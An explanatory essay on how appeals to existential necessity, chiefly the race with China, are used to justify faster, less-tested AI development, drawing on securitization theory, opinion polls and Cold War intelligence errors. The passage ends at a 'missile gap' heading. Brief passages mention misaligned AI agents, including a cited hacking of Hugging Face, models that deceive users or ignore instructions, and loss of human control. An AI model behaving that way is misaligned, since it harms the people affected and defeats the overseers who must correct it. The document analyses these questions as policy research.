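# How appeals to existential necessity justify risky moves in AI competition

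## What an appeal to existential necessity claims

An appeal to existential necessity is the argument that a threat to survival leaves no acceptable alternative to a measure that would otherwise be too risky or forbidden. Governments have long made this argument in wartime. In the competition to build advanced AI, executives and officials use it to defend building faster, testing less, regulating less or acting against a rival. In the United States, they usually name China as the rival.

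A recent example comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading American AI company Anthropic. On 6 December 2026 he wrote on social media that "the US AI industry should not unilaterally pause", though it should join a pause that was global, verifiable and included China. He put the chances of such a pause at "very low" but added that "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). His version of the appeal is mild, since he wants development to go more slowly and thinks democracies can manage that if chip export controls and tighter security at the companies hold China back. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, attached no such conditions in September when he said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China, according to Qi's *US AI ‘slow down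 vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), which cites Reuters. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive Graylin summed up the everyday version of the argument as "if we slow down, China won't", and then called it "complete BS".

Anyone who nods along to "no pause without China" has agreed to a good deal more than the sentence contains. Chinese developers would have to carry on while Americans stopped. They would have to catch up or pull ahead as a result, and that would have to be dangerous enough to outweigh the dangers of carrying on at home. Nothing between stopping and carrying on could be good enough. All of this may be right, but speakers rarely spell it out, and a listener who feels the urgency may not notice the gaps. (Scholars of international relations study how such claims turn an issue into an emergency under the name "securitization".)

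### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and most of them depend heavily on chips from Nvidia. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the best-known Chinese developers.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is loosely AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though there is no agreed threshold for it. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) describes *superintelligence* as systems that could outperform all humans at every cognitive task. Much of the talk about survival concerns superintelligence or the steps leading to it, since a slightly better chatbot doesn't threaten a country's existence. One possible route to superintelligence is *recursive self-improvement*,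 in which AI systems improve themselves or build their own successors, so that a small lead might quickly become a large one.

*Alignment* is the work of making a model's actions match human values and intentions. If that work fails, people fear a *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them. Developers have already seen smaller failures. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) cites a series of incidents with misaligned AI agents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

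Before releasing a model, a careful developer tests whether it can help someone build a weapon or break into computers, and whether it deceives its users or ignores instructions. The developer then adds safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and limits on who gets access. This work takes staff, computing power and time. A company in a hurry can cut safety corners by shortening a month of tests to a week, accepting a weaker filter, or releasing the model while its testers still have open questions.

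An appeal to existential necessity gives a reason to do less safety work even if that work is worth doing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use) "have significant costs". Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, also quotes him as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects a coordinated slowdown, arguing that legal liability already gives each company reason to train its models safely. The two disagree about coordination, but neither disputes that safety work is worth doing.

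### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The rival is close or gaining.
2. The rival's success would threaten our survival.
3. The proposed measure would prevent that.
4. No safer measure would.
5. The risk the measure adds is smaller than the risk it removes.

Suppose a ship's captain announces that pirates are chasing the ship and orders the crew to run the boiler above its safe pressure. If the other ship is falling behind, there is nothing to escape from. If it is a customs boat, capture means only a fine. If the pirates would catch the ship even at the higher pressure, the extra steam achieves nothing. If a guarded harbour is twenty minutes away, the captain can reach it at normal pressure. And if the boiler is more likely to kill the crew than the pirates are, the crew should risk the pirates instead. Any one of these conditions defeats the captain's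 argument, though there might still be some other good reason to hurry.

The premises need not be certain. Suppose the pirates have a 50% chance of catching the ship, would kill the crew in 40% of captures, and would catch the ship half as often if it had the extra steam. The extra steam then lowers the crew's risk of being killed by pirates by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. That is enough to justify a 3% chance of a fatal boiler explosion, but not a 15% chance. Doubts about the first three premises therefore don't refute the appeal outright, but they reduce the benefit and so the amount of danger the measure can justify. Because the harbour is another option, overheating the boiler has to be better than going there, not just better than doing nothing.

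With AI, even the first premise depends on what one measures. In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* that "China is going to win the AI race", then later the same day described China as "nanoseconds behind America" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*, 2025). Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States leads by only a few months in research and development but has about nine times China's computing power for AI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) places the United States ahead in large models and software agents and China ahead in physical AI. The race can fairly be called close in models but not in computing power, so a speaker can choose whichever measure suits the case.

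Johnson's phrase "competitive edge" shows how easily the second premise gets left out. Losing an edge is bad for business and perhaps for defence, but a country can survive it. For a lead in AI to threaten a rival's survival, it would have to be something like a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a lead in AI would bring such dominance. He asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also count.

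He then adds a question that seems harder to answer. If AI becomes powerful enough to sweep those other things aside, why assume that the United States would still control its own? This ties the second premise to the fifth. The more powerful one expects the rival's AI to be, the more dangerous one's own rushed version is likely to be, so the argument shouldn't combine a high estimate of the rival AI's power with a low estimate of the danger from one's own.

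Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, argues that racing may do little to keep China behind. He writes that much Chinese progress has come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies would then advance mainly at the American pace, so faster American progress would speed up China's too. Hyams concludes that China would probably slow down if the United States did. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond his evidence, since Chinese companies with their own researchers and chips could keep improving, though more slowly.

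The fourth premise is where speakers most often skip a step, by comparing full speed with a complete and permanent halt. There are other options:

- Parrack would cap the computing power that companies spend on research and development while they go on deploying the AI they have.
- The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that stops work on new capabilities, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows its example.
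- Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes stopping alone with no plan for what happens if others race on. If a global pause proves impossible, he would have the more careful companies spend whatever lead they have on alignment research and release their systems just before the others catch up.

Any of these alternatives might fail. Alexander calls his own fallback dangerous, and Irving concedes that a conditional pause would require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about their competitors, which they seldom do. Still, a speaker who relies on the fourth premise has to show that the alternatives would fail or be no safer than the risky move.

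Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, comes close to stating the fifth premise. "My general bias on AI is it is dangerous", he said in an interview summarised in OODA Loop's *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous*, before adding that "either we win or China will win". In September 2026 he warned that falling behind in AI may be a greater danger to countries than the technology's own harmful effects, according to IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026). Karp thus grants that the technology is dangerous but ranks that danger second. The premise is only as sound as the estimates of both dangers behind this ranking. Parrack weighs the same two dangers and finds that the United States could accept slower research, because it would keep its lead in computing power. He assumes, however, that slowing down improves safety.

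### Whether it is true, sincere or profitable

People who argue about appeals to necessity tend to treat three questions as one: whether the claim is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker benefits from it. Chip counts and model tests help answer the first. Private documents help answer the second, as does watching what speakers do when acting on the claim would require them to give something up. Contracts, shareholdings and the rules a speaker would escape help answer the third.

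Suppose the ship's owners pay the captain a bonus for early arrival. The bonus is a good reason to look at the horizon before taking his word about the pirates, but it doesn't affect where they are.

Huang's position resembles the captain's. Nvidia sells the chips used in an AI race, and he gave his warning while complaining that American states might produce "50 new regulations". Axios took the warning as a sign of frustration with calls for regulation. But he also said that Beijing was subsidising energy for companies that run Chinese chips, and outsiders can check that claim whatever his motives. Karp's case is less clear. His company has won large government contracts, and in Axios' *Alex Karp unplugged* (2025) he says that the world's chance of survival rises as America becomes more dominant. This could be salesmanship, but it is equally possible that he chose to run a company that sells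 to the American government because he already believed it.

Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, calls the claim of an existential race with China a "self-serving con", which answers all three questions at once. His evidence is better than the phrase, and each piece of it addresses a different question. The financial ties of the loudest advocates of speed show who profits. The US government's decision to reopen sales of Nvidia chips to China bears on whether officials believe the claim, since they would be unlikely to supply a country they truly feared, though some might think the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Only his figure for computing power, which gives Chinese companies an estimated 5% of the world's total, is evidence against the claim itself, and it is equally strong whether or not advocates of racing own shares. Hyams is a board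 member of a political committee that supports limits on AI, so his figures deserve the same checking as Huang's.

### The same argument for restraint

The five premises don't require the threat to be a foreign country. If the threat is AI itself, they support a pause or a ban: dangerous AI is near, it would threaten human survival, stopping development would prevent that, nothing milder would, and stopping would do less harm than it would prevent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and his colleague Marina Favaro gave a version of the first premise in June 2026, when they warned that AI able to develop its own successors is closer than the industry had assumed. The News International's *Anthropic co-founder warns AI industry needs 'brake pedal' now* (2026) reported that they also said the industry has no way to slow down or stop if something goes wrong.

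In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) defends the last premise about as bluntly as Karp does. She writes that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with the stakes of regulating it too little. She also thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to go a very long time without restarting it, and compares people who worry about this to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again.

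Her opponents reply that restraint brings its own dangers. After the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in frontier training at a conference in November 2026, the entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin (2026) in *DealBook AGI panel*. A year earlier, on the other side of the debate, Karp had called a surveillance state preferable to a Chinese victory in AI, according to Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Says a Surveillance State Is Preferable*. Hodak's objection has much more force against a ban that someone must enforce everywhere than against Irving's single company that pauses on its own terms.

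Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for the state-run *Global Times* read the American calls for a slowdown, including Amodei's, as a way to contain China and preserve an American lead. Amodei openly wants to keep that lead, but this doesn't settle whether unaligned AI is as dangerous as he thinks. However, Hajdari (2026) reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies want Washington to help control the pace of the race. Many of them presumably earn more if their companies grow faster, so they are more likely to be sincere, though they could still be wrong about the danger.

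## How an issue becomes a matter of survival

An appeal to necessity can persuade people long before anyone checks its premises. The best-known account of how this happens is securitization theory, which dates from the end of the Cold War. *Securitization* is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal rules.

The idea goes back to the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver, who took it from the philosophy of language. Philosophers use the term *speech act* for an utterance that does something rather than describes something, as when a person gets married by saying "I do" at a wedding. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver argues that calling something a matter of security is also a speech act, because a leader who does so claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it.

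### The steps of the move

In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed this into a full theory, which Baele and Thomson outline in *Securitization Theory*. A speaker declares that something valuable, the *referent object*, faces a threat to its existence, and calls for an urgent measure that normal politics would not allow. This attempt, called a *securitizing move*, succeeds if an audience accepts both the threat and the measure. Wæver had earlier written that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", so giving the audience the power to refuse was a substantial change.

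The book lists three conditions that help a move succeed. The first is that the speaker follows the usual plot of such claims, with a point of no return and a way out. The second is that the speaker has authority with the audience. The third is that the supposed threat already looks dangerous, as it is easier to raise an alarm about tanks on the border than about a trade deficit. Stritzel (2007) argues that the theory's central concepts are often too vague and don't fit together well, and almost any success or failure can indeed be attributed to one of the three conditions afterwards.

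Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) contains a nearly complete example, in which he writes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". Aschenbrenner holds no public office, but he has an insider's authority because he used to work at OpenAI. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) identifies his referent object as the "free world", represented by the United States. The threat is that China gets superintelligence first, by building or stealing it. The extraordinary measure is a government project to build superintelligence, much like the wartime programme that produced the atomic bomb. His audience includes the officials who could start such a project.

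The conditions are mostly favourable too. The essay sets a deadline and offers a way out, and American officials already regard China as a rival. Superintelligence is harder to picture than a tank, which may be one reason the essay relies on the threat from China.

It is less clear whether the move succeeded. Later in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. One official audience had therefore accepted much the same threat and remedy. This doesn't show that Aschenbrenner persuaded the commission, and its recommendation did not itself create a programme. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that he founded an AI investment firm, so he may also profit from the claim.

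Many statements about AI make only part of the case that survival is at stake. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025 by saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Cruz named a rival and a remedy, but he described a contest rather than a threat to survival. His remedy also fits the theory awkwardly. Wæver and his colleagues had in mind leaders who visibly break rules, for example by imposing a curfew or sending in the army. Cruz wanted Congress to refrain from writing rules, which requires no emergency powers. An appeal to necessity in AI can thus succeed without any visible break with normal politics.

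This would not surprise a second group of scholars, the Paris School, whose best-known members are Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans. They look for securitization in the daily work of officials more than in speeches. *European non-traditional security theory* calls their approach "insecuritization theory". Baele and Thomson give the examples of putting up a border fence, linking a security database to a non-security one, and setting up a specialist agency. After enough of these decisions, officials and the public treat migrants as a danger, even if nobody has declared an emergency.

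Something similar has happened with AI in the United States, where the Department of Homeland Security has become more involved through its cybersecurity agency and its office for countering weapons of mass destruction. Once such an office is responsible for AI, its staff will look for the kinds of danger they know how to handle. Someone who studied only the speeches would miss this, while someone who studied only the offices would have trouble explaining why politicians created them, so the two schools are more complementary than their disagreements suggest.

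### Threat language and risk language

Suppose a new model can help an amateur design a dangerous virus. One official warns that a hostile state will use such models against the country within two years, and asks for a secret crash programme to get ahead of that state. Her colleague says such models make attacks and accidents more likely no matter who has them, and asks for tests before release and checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

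The first official is using *threat language*, which involves a named enemy, urgency and exceptional measures. The second is using *risk language*, in which the harm is diffuse and the answer is precaution and ordinary regulation. In normal politics, by contrast, people would weigh the model's dangers against its benefits, as they do with cars. Appeals to necessity depend mostly on threat language, because it is hard to argue that a drastic measure is the only option when many modest precautions would each reduce the danger a little.

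Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both languages in 25 American "speech acts", from one-sentence statements to long reports. These came from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. The researchers labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" appeared 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, compared with 575 for "militarization", 457 for "regulation", 383 for "threat" and 255 for "adversary".

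"Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only 7 times. Some of that gap exists because "risk" was three times as common as "threat", but even after adjusting for this, "regulation" was about three times as likely to appear with "risk". American speakers seldom mentioned regulation when they talked about an enemy. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

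The language also varied with the speaker. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all the codes and "militarization" 1.60%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the president, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells infer that an institution's mandate shapes its language, and that defence bodies tend to speak of threats. They also suggest the difference might come from the party in power, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term, but they have too few documents to tell. Comparing the order with the commission's report can't separate the two explanations, because they come from different administrations as well as different kinds of institution.

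The researchers chose a small corpus by hand. They searched government websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the study can't show how common such language is in American government generally. CNN and the *New York Times* represent the whole press, and a few long reports can dominate the totals. The documents also predate Trump's second term.

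Some of the labels are debatable too, and the article mentions no check by a second coder. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify as threat language the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement names no enemy and asks for no exceptional measure, although extinction is a threat to survival. The researchers recommend risk language because they expect it to make lasting cooperation easier. That is plausible, but they studied what people said, not which policies followed.

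### What three governments mean by safety

After an audience accepts that AI is a security matter, officials still have to turn that concern into forms, tests and licences. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) argue that the United States, the European Union and China do this so differently that they are no longer governing the same thing. They recorded which terms appeared together within 15-word spans of official policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They then scored each pair on a scale where 0 means the terms appear together no more often than chance and 1 means they always appear together.

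In the EU's texts, "safety" was most closely tied to "health", which fits a system that certifies AI the way it certifies machinery or medical devices. In the American texts it was most closely tied to "robustness", so Guo and Zhang conclude that Americans treat safety as an engineering property. In the Chinese texts, the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability", and the most influential terms in the network concerned generated content and its labelling. Guo and Zhang take this as a sign that the state is concerned above all with social order.

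The evidence for the three findings is very uneven, though. A window that moves one word at a time catches each word 15 times, so dividing their window counts by 15 gives the smallest number of times that the word can have appeared:

| Texts | Term closest to "safety" | Score | Least number of appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.517 | 65 |
| United States | robustness | 0.383 | 1 |
| China | stability | 0.242 | 9 |

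"Robustness" appears in 15 windows of the American texts, so it apparently occurs there only once, as does "reliability", the second-ranked term. The European result is solid and the Chinese one suggestive, but the American one rests on one or two sentences, which can't show how a government understands safety. The American picture has better support elsewhere in the data, where the influential terms are fields such as education, employment and finance, as one would expect from a country that leaves much regulation to separate agencies.

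Guo and Zhang also argue that international coordination fails because the three governments have no shared object to coordinate on. If true, this would matter a great deal for the appeal to necessity, since anyone making that appeal has to rule out a pause that includes China. But governments can agree to limit something measurable, such as computing power, without meaning the same thing by "safety". Guo and Zhang reject the idea of competition over a single asset, but the wording of regulations doesn't rule out that the United States and China are competing for the same chips and the same military advantages. As they acknowledge, policy texts set out an ideal and may differ from what officials do.

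### When the thing to protect is humanity

The referent object can be larger than a state. Buzan and Wæver call it *macrosecuritization* when a speaker asks for protection of humanity, or of another group that spans many countries. The Center for AI Safety's statement attempts this. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, also attempts it in statements that ask for international governance of a danger that could be "catastrophic or even existential". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that most of the technical organisations and experts in their corpus spoke this way, with Aschenbrenner among the exceptions.

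Such attempts have a poor record. In his dissertation, the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to act against dangers to all of humanity, and compared cases that include the control of atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole and AI. According to his abstract, reproduced in *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, success or failure depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or are rivals. No world government can act for humanity, so the great powers have to do it. When they are rivals, each usually worries more about the other gaining an advantage than about the danger to everyone. After 1945, for example, scientists and some officials proposed international control of atomic energy, but the United States and the Soviet Union each came to fear the other's bomb more than the danger that atomic weapons posed to everyone.

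Buzan and Wæver suggest that the national version is so strong because nations can define themselves against a clear outsider, whereas humanity has none. People who warn of a loss of control describe AI as such an outsider, but it is a less convincing enemy than a foreign army because each government also hopes to use it.

Sears's explanation is persuasive, but if a macrosecuritization counts as successful only when the great powers treat a danger as a common one, then agreement among them is almost part of what success means and can't explain much of it. The explanation is most useful where one can observe the rivalry before the failure, as with atomic energy.

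Measures that a country takes out of fear for itself can also benefit others. The United States gave up its biological weapons partly to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons, and the international convention against them came later. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think AI could follow the same path. If Washington made companies guard their models against Chinese theft, it would also keep those models from terrorists. In their account, the danger a speaker describes matters more than whether the speaker names the nation or humanity. Governments that share a fear of what AI might do have more reason to cooperate than governments that fear losing the race.

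Speaking for humanity also has dangers. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to Sears by asking whether a security policy for the whole species would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Someone who claims to protect everyone can ask for more than someone who claims to protect one country, and there is nobody outside humanity to object.

### Whether audiences accept the move

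In securitization theory, an issue becomes a matter of survival only if an audience accepts it as one, but Wertman and Kaunert (2023), in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, call the audience one of the least developed concepts in the original version. To test whether people become less willing to regulate AI when a speaker mentions China, researchers could ask two random halves of a sample the same question about regulation and mention China to only one of them.

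The closest experiment, which the Center for the Governance of AI reports in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, is from 2019 and asked about something slightly different. Every participant read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read nothing more, while others read one of three short news articles, assigned at random:

- a security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China;
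- Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war;
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and appealed to the common good of humanity.

They all then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

The nationalist article had little effect on either answer. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment by 27%. Even the comparison group had read about the arms race, so the experiment can't show what the mention of China did by itself, or establish that appeals to necessity fail. The nationalist article may have added little because the introduction had already made its point. Participants also saw less conflict between racing and cooperating than experts tend to. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), and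 29% of those who favoured cooperation also wanted more military investment.

A more recent pilot, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, had people consider a scenario in which AI drives countries into conflict. Their average estimate of the chance that the United States and China would agree on a robust pause rose from 13% to 19%. With only 42 participants, the difference could easily be due to chance. The pilot also measured what people expected, not what they wanted.

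Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead as a result. TIME reported an earlier poll in which a large majority doubted that the United States should race China without regulation at home. Jones (2026) reports in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that a third poll found AI guardrails more popular than leading China in technology. A campaign of creative organisations with an interest in the result commissioned that poll.

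A poll by the advocacy group America's New Majority Project points the other way. More respondents agreed than disagreed that Americans would be in greater danger if the Chinese Communist Party led the world in AI than if AI developed rapidly at home. The group concludes that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support" for restrictions, but it concedes that rapid development remains a minority position. These results contradict one another less than they seem to, because a person can think Chinese leadership is the greater danger and still want strict rules, especially if she doubts that the rules would give China the lead.

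The public accepts some of the premises. When the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June, 43% said it was extremely or very important that their country lead the world in AI, while 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Three times as many said China was more advanced in AI than said the United States was, though many were unsure. Most Americans who have an opinion thus believe that the rival is close or ahead, which is the first premise of the appeal, but many still want regulation.

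Fear of AI is linked to support both for regulating it and for using it militarily. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, in a survey across seven countries, people who saw AI as a high risk were more in favour of regulating it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which draws on 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military uses, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Perhaps people who think a technology is dangerous want their own army to have it. Both findings are correlations, so other differences between the respondents could explain them.

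The public may be the wrong audience to study for many of the decisions that matter here. A senator or an official can block a safety rule without asking voters, and Washington seems much easier to persuade. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret there to Transformer, in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This is one informed person's impression, but if she is right, an appeal to necessity can succeed in Washington even if it fails to persuade most of the country.

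### Acceptance and truth

An obvious objection to securitization theory is that it leaves out what people most want to know, which is whether the threat is real. The theory can explain how a group comes to believe that its survival is at stake, but the steps are the same whether the belief is true or false.

Wæver replies that he never set out to answer that question. He holds that national security is a practice among states and their leaders, with its own rules, and that one should not measure it against "some real or true yardstick". States often take no emergency measures against real dangers but take them against lesser ones, so the danger alone can't explain the response, and somebody has to study what else does. Vuori, who defends this reading of the theory, adds that it keeps responsibility with those who "speak security". If a danger doesn't by itself force anyone to declare an emergency,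 whoever declares one has made a choice and is responsible for it.

It is reasonable for one person to study how an alarm spread while another checks whether the threat is real. But the theory's founders also recommend a return to normal politics, which they call the "optimal long range option". They regard securitization as generally bad because it narrows debate and concentrates power. It is hard to see how they can recommend this so broadly while setting aside whether the threats are real. If a rival were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or if AI were about to escape human control, slow and open bargaining could be the more dangerous choice. Other scholars have noticed this problem, and one of them, Rita Floyd, has proposed criteria for when securitization is morally right.

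Baele and Thomson's textbook case shows why applying the recommendation requires facts about the threat. In March 2020 President Emmanuel Macron told the French that they were "at war" with a virus and that his measures were necessary for their security. He had authority, named a threat and took extraordinary measures, and much of his audience accepted them. The virus was also killing people. Macron could have given the same speech about a harmless virus, and his listeners would have needed the hospital figures to tell the difference.

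## How Cold War threat estimates went wrong in both directions

Macron's listeners could look up the hospital figures, but Americans who heard in the 1950s that the Soviet Union was overtaking them could not check the claim. The government kept its figures secret, and many of them were guesses anyway. The CIA has since declassified many of these estimates, along with records of disagreements among the people who made them, so anyone can now compare what American officials feared with what the Soviet Union had. The officials were often badly wrong, and they sometimes underestimated the threat as well as overestimating it.

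### Wrong estimates and inflated ones

*Threat inflation* means presenting a danger as greater or more urgent than the evidence available at the time supports. Thrall and Cramer's *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (2009) defines it as an effort by elites to create concern beyond what "disinterested analysis would justify". That definition suggests intent, but an official can also inflate a threat he sincerely believes in.

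On either definition, a danger that never arrived wasn't necessarily inflated. An engineer who closes a bridge because a crack looks deep hasn't inflated the danger if the crack turns out to be only in the paint, and one who ignores the crack hasn't shown good judgement just because the bridge stays up.

In a 2004 article on the case for invading Iraq, the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann listed signs of threat inflation that observers can spot without knowing the outcome. A speaker may make claims that go beyond what disinterested experts find plausible, assume the worst on many unrelated questions at once, or demand more proof of good news than of bad. He may also argue in a circle, citing hostile intentions as proof of hidden weapons and the hidden weapons as proof of hostile intentions. These signs are harder to apply to the Cold War than they seem, because nearly everyone who could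 see the evidence worked for an organisation with a stake in the answer.

### A German bomb and a Soviet one

The first atomic race began with a reasonable fear that Nazi Germany might build a bomb. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany soon stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission research might lead to a new type of bomb. The United States eventually set up the Manhattan Project to build one, and many refugee scientists joined because they thought Hitler might get one first.

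An intelligence unit called the Alsos mission followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of a leading German physicist and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The following spring, the mission found a small experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction. German officials had given up in 1942 on building a bomb in time for the war.

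The Manhattan Project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 because his reason for joining was gone, but hardly anyone followed him. By then Roosevelt and Churchill had already discussed using the bomb against Japan, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. These purposes differed from the one that had started the work. An appeal to necessity can thus be sound at first but no longer hold a few years later, while the project it justified continues with a large staff and new purposes.

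American estimators then made the opposite mistake about their next rival, the Soviet Union. In July 1949 they thought it could test an atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably would in mid-1953. It tested one on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris over the North Pacific a few days later, but a CIA memorandum of 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. The estimators had assumed the Soviets were short of uranium, and they didn't know how much spies such as Klaus Fuchs had passed on from inside the Manhattan Project.

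Within a year, estimates went from understating the Soviet nuclear threat to overstating it. In August 1950 the CIA credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs, when the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

The shock of 1949 also led to NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950 that called for a large military build-up. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the drafting. The paper was meant for top American officials, starting with the president, who was reluctant to spend the money. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later conceded that he and his colleagues may have made their points "clearer than truth". *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) places such appeals to fear in a long tradition shared by both American parties.

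NSC-68 made little use of intelligence. Garthoff found a single reference to a CIA evaluation, a forecast that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. NSC-68 used the forecast to name 1954 the year of greatest danger, but left out the CIA's view that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. The omission is a fair example of threat inflation, even if the build-up was justified on other grounds. The CIA dropped that view two months later, under pressure from the military intelligence offices and the State Department. President Truman hesitated until North Korea invaded the South in June, which probably did more to persuade him than the paper had. Defence spending then roughly tripled.

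### The bomber gap

In 1955 the Soviet air force displayed its new long-range jet bomber, the Bison, at an air show in Moscow. About ten Bisons, probably all that existed, flew past the reviewing stand, then circled round and flew past again in a different formation. American analysts thought they had seen at least 20. Allowing for aircraft that were elsewhere or under repair, they estimated that the Soviet Union might have 40, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

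The trick worked, but it accounts for only a small part of the error. Between 1955 and 1957 American intelligence projected a force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, while the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers. Most of the excess came from an assumption about what Soviet leaders would want. The analysts admitted in a formal estimate of March 1956 that their evidence was incomplete and that they had relied partly on "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements". They reasoned that a country that wanted to destroy American nuclear forces would need many bombers. They also mentioned that Moscow might prefer to concentrate on missiles, as it did.

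The Air Force made the projections, and the CIA and the other agencies accepted them at first. The Air Force also flew the B-52, an American heavy bomber, and wanted more. The government sped up B-52 production, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site.

The correction came from the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. In July 1956 U-2 pilots photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons. President Eisenhower could then turn down Air Force requests for extra B-52s to "catch up", according to *Metz, France*, a museum's page on the U-2 flights. But he couldn't tell the public why. When the CIA cut its figures that autumn, it had to conceal the source of the new ones, so members of Congress who suspected a political motive had no way to check. Eisenhower "took heavy flak" for playing down the threat, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber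 Gap* (2012) puts it, and the alarm faded only in 1958.

During the same years, the same analysts underestimated the Soviet medium bomber force, which could reach Europe but not most of the United States. They expected it to level off at about 700 aircraft, but by 1960 it had more than twice as many. Garthoff attributes this error to *mirror-imaging*, the habit of assuming that a rival thinks as one does. American planners cared most about intercontinental attacks and assumed that Soviet planners did too, but Soviet planners were at least as worried about American and allied bases near Soviet territory.

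Exaggeration alone can't explain estimates that were too high in some respects and too low in others. The Air Force wanted more B-52s, which may explain why the high estimate of heavy bombers was so welcome, but the analysts also misjudged what kind of war the Soviet Union was preparing for.

### The missile gap

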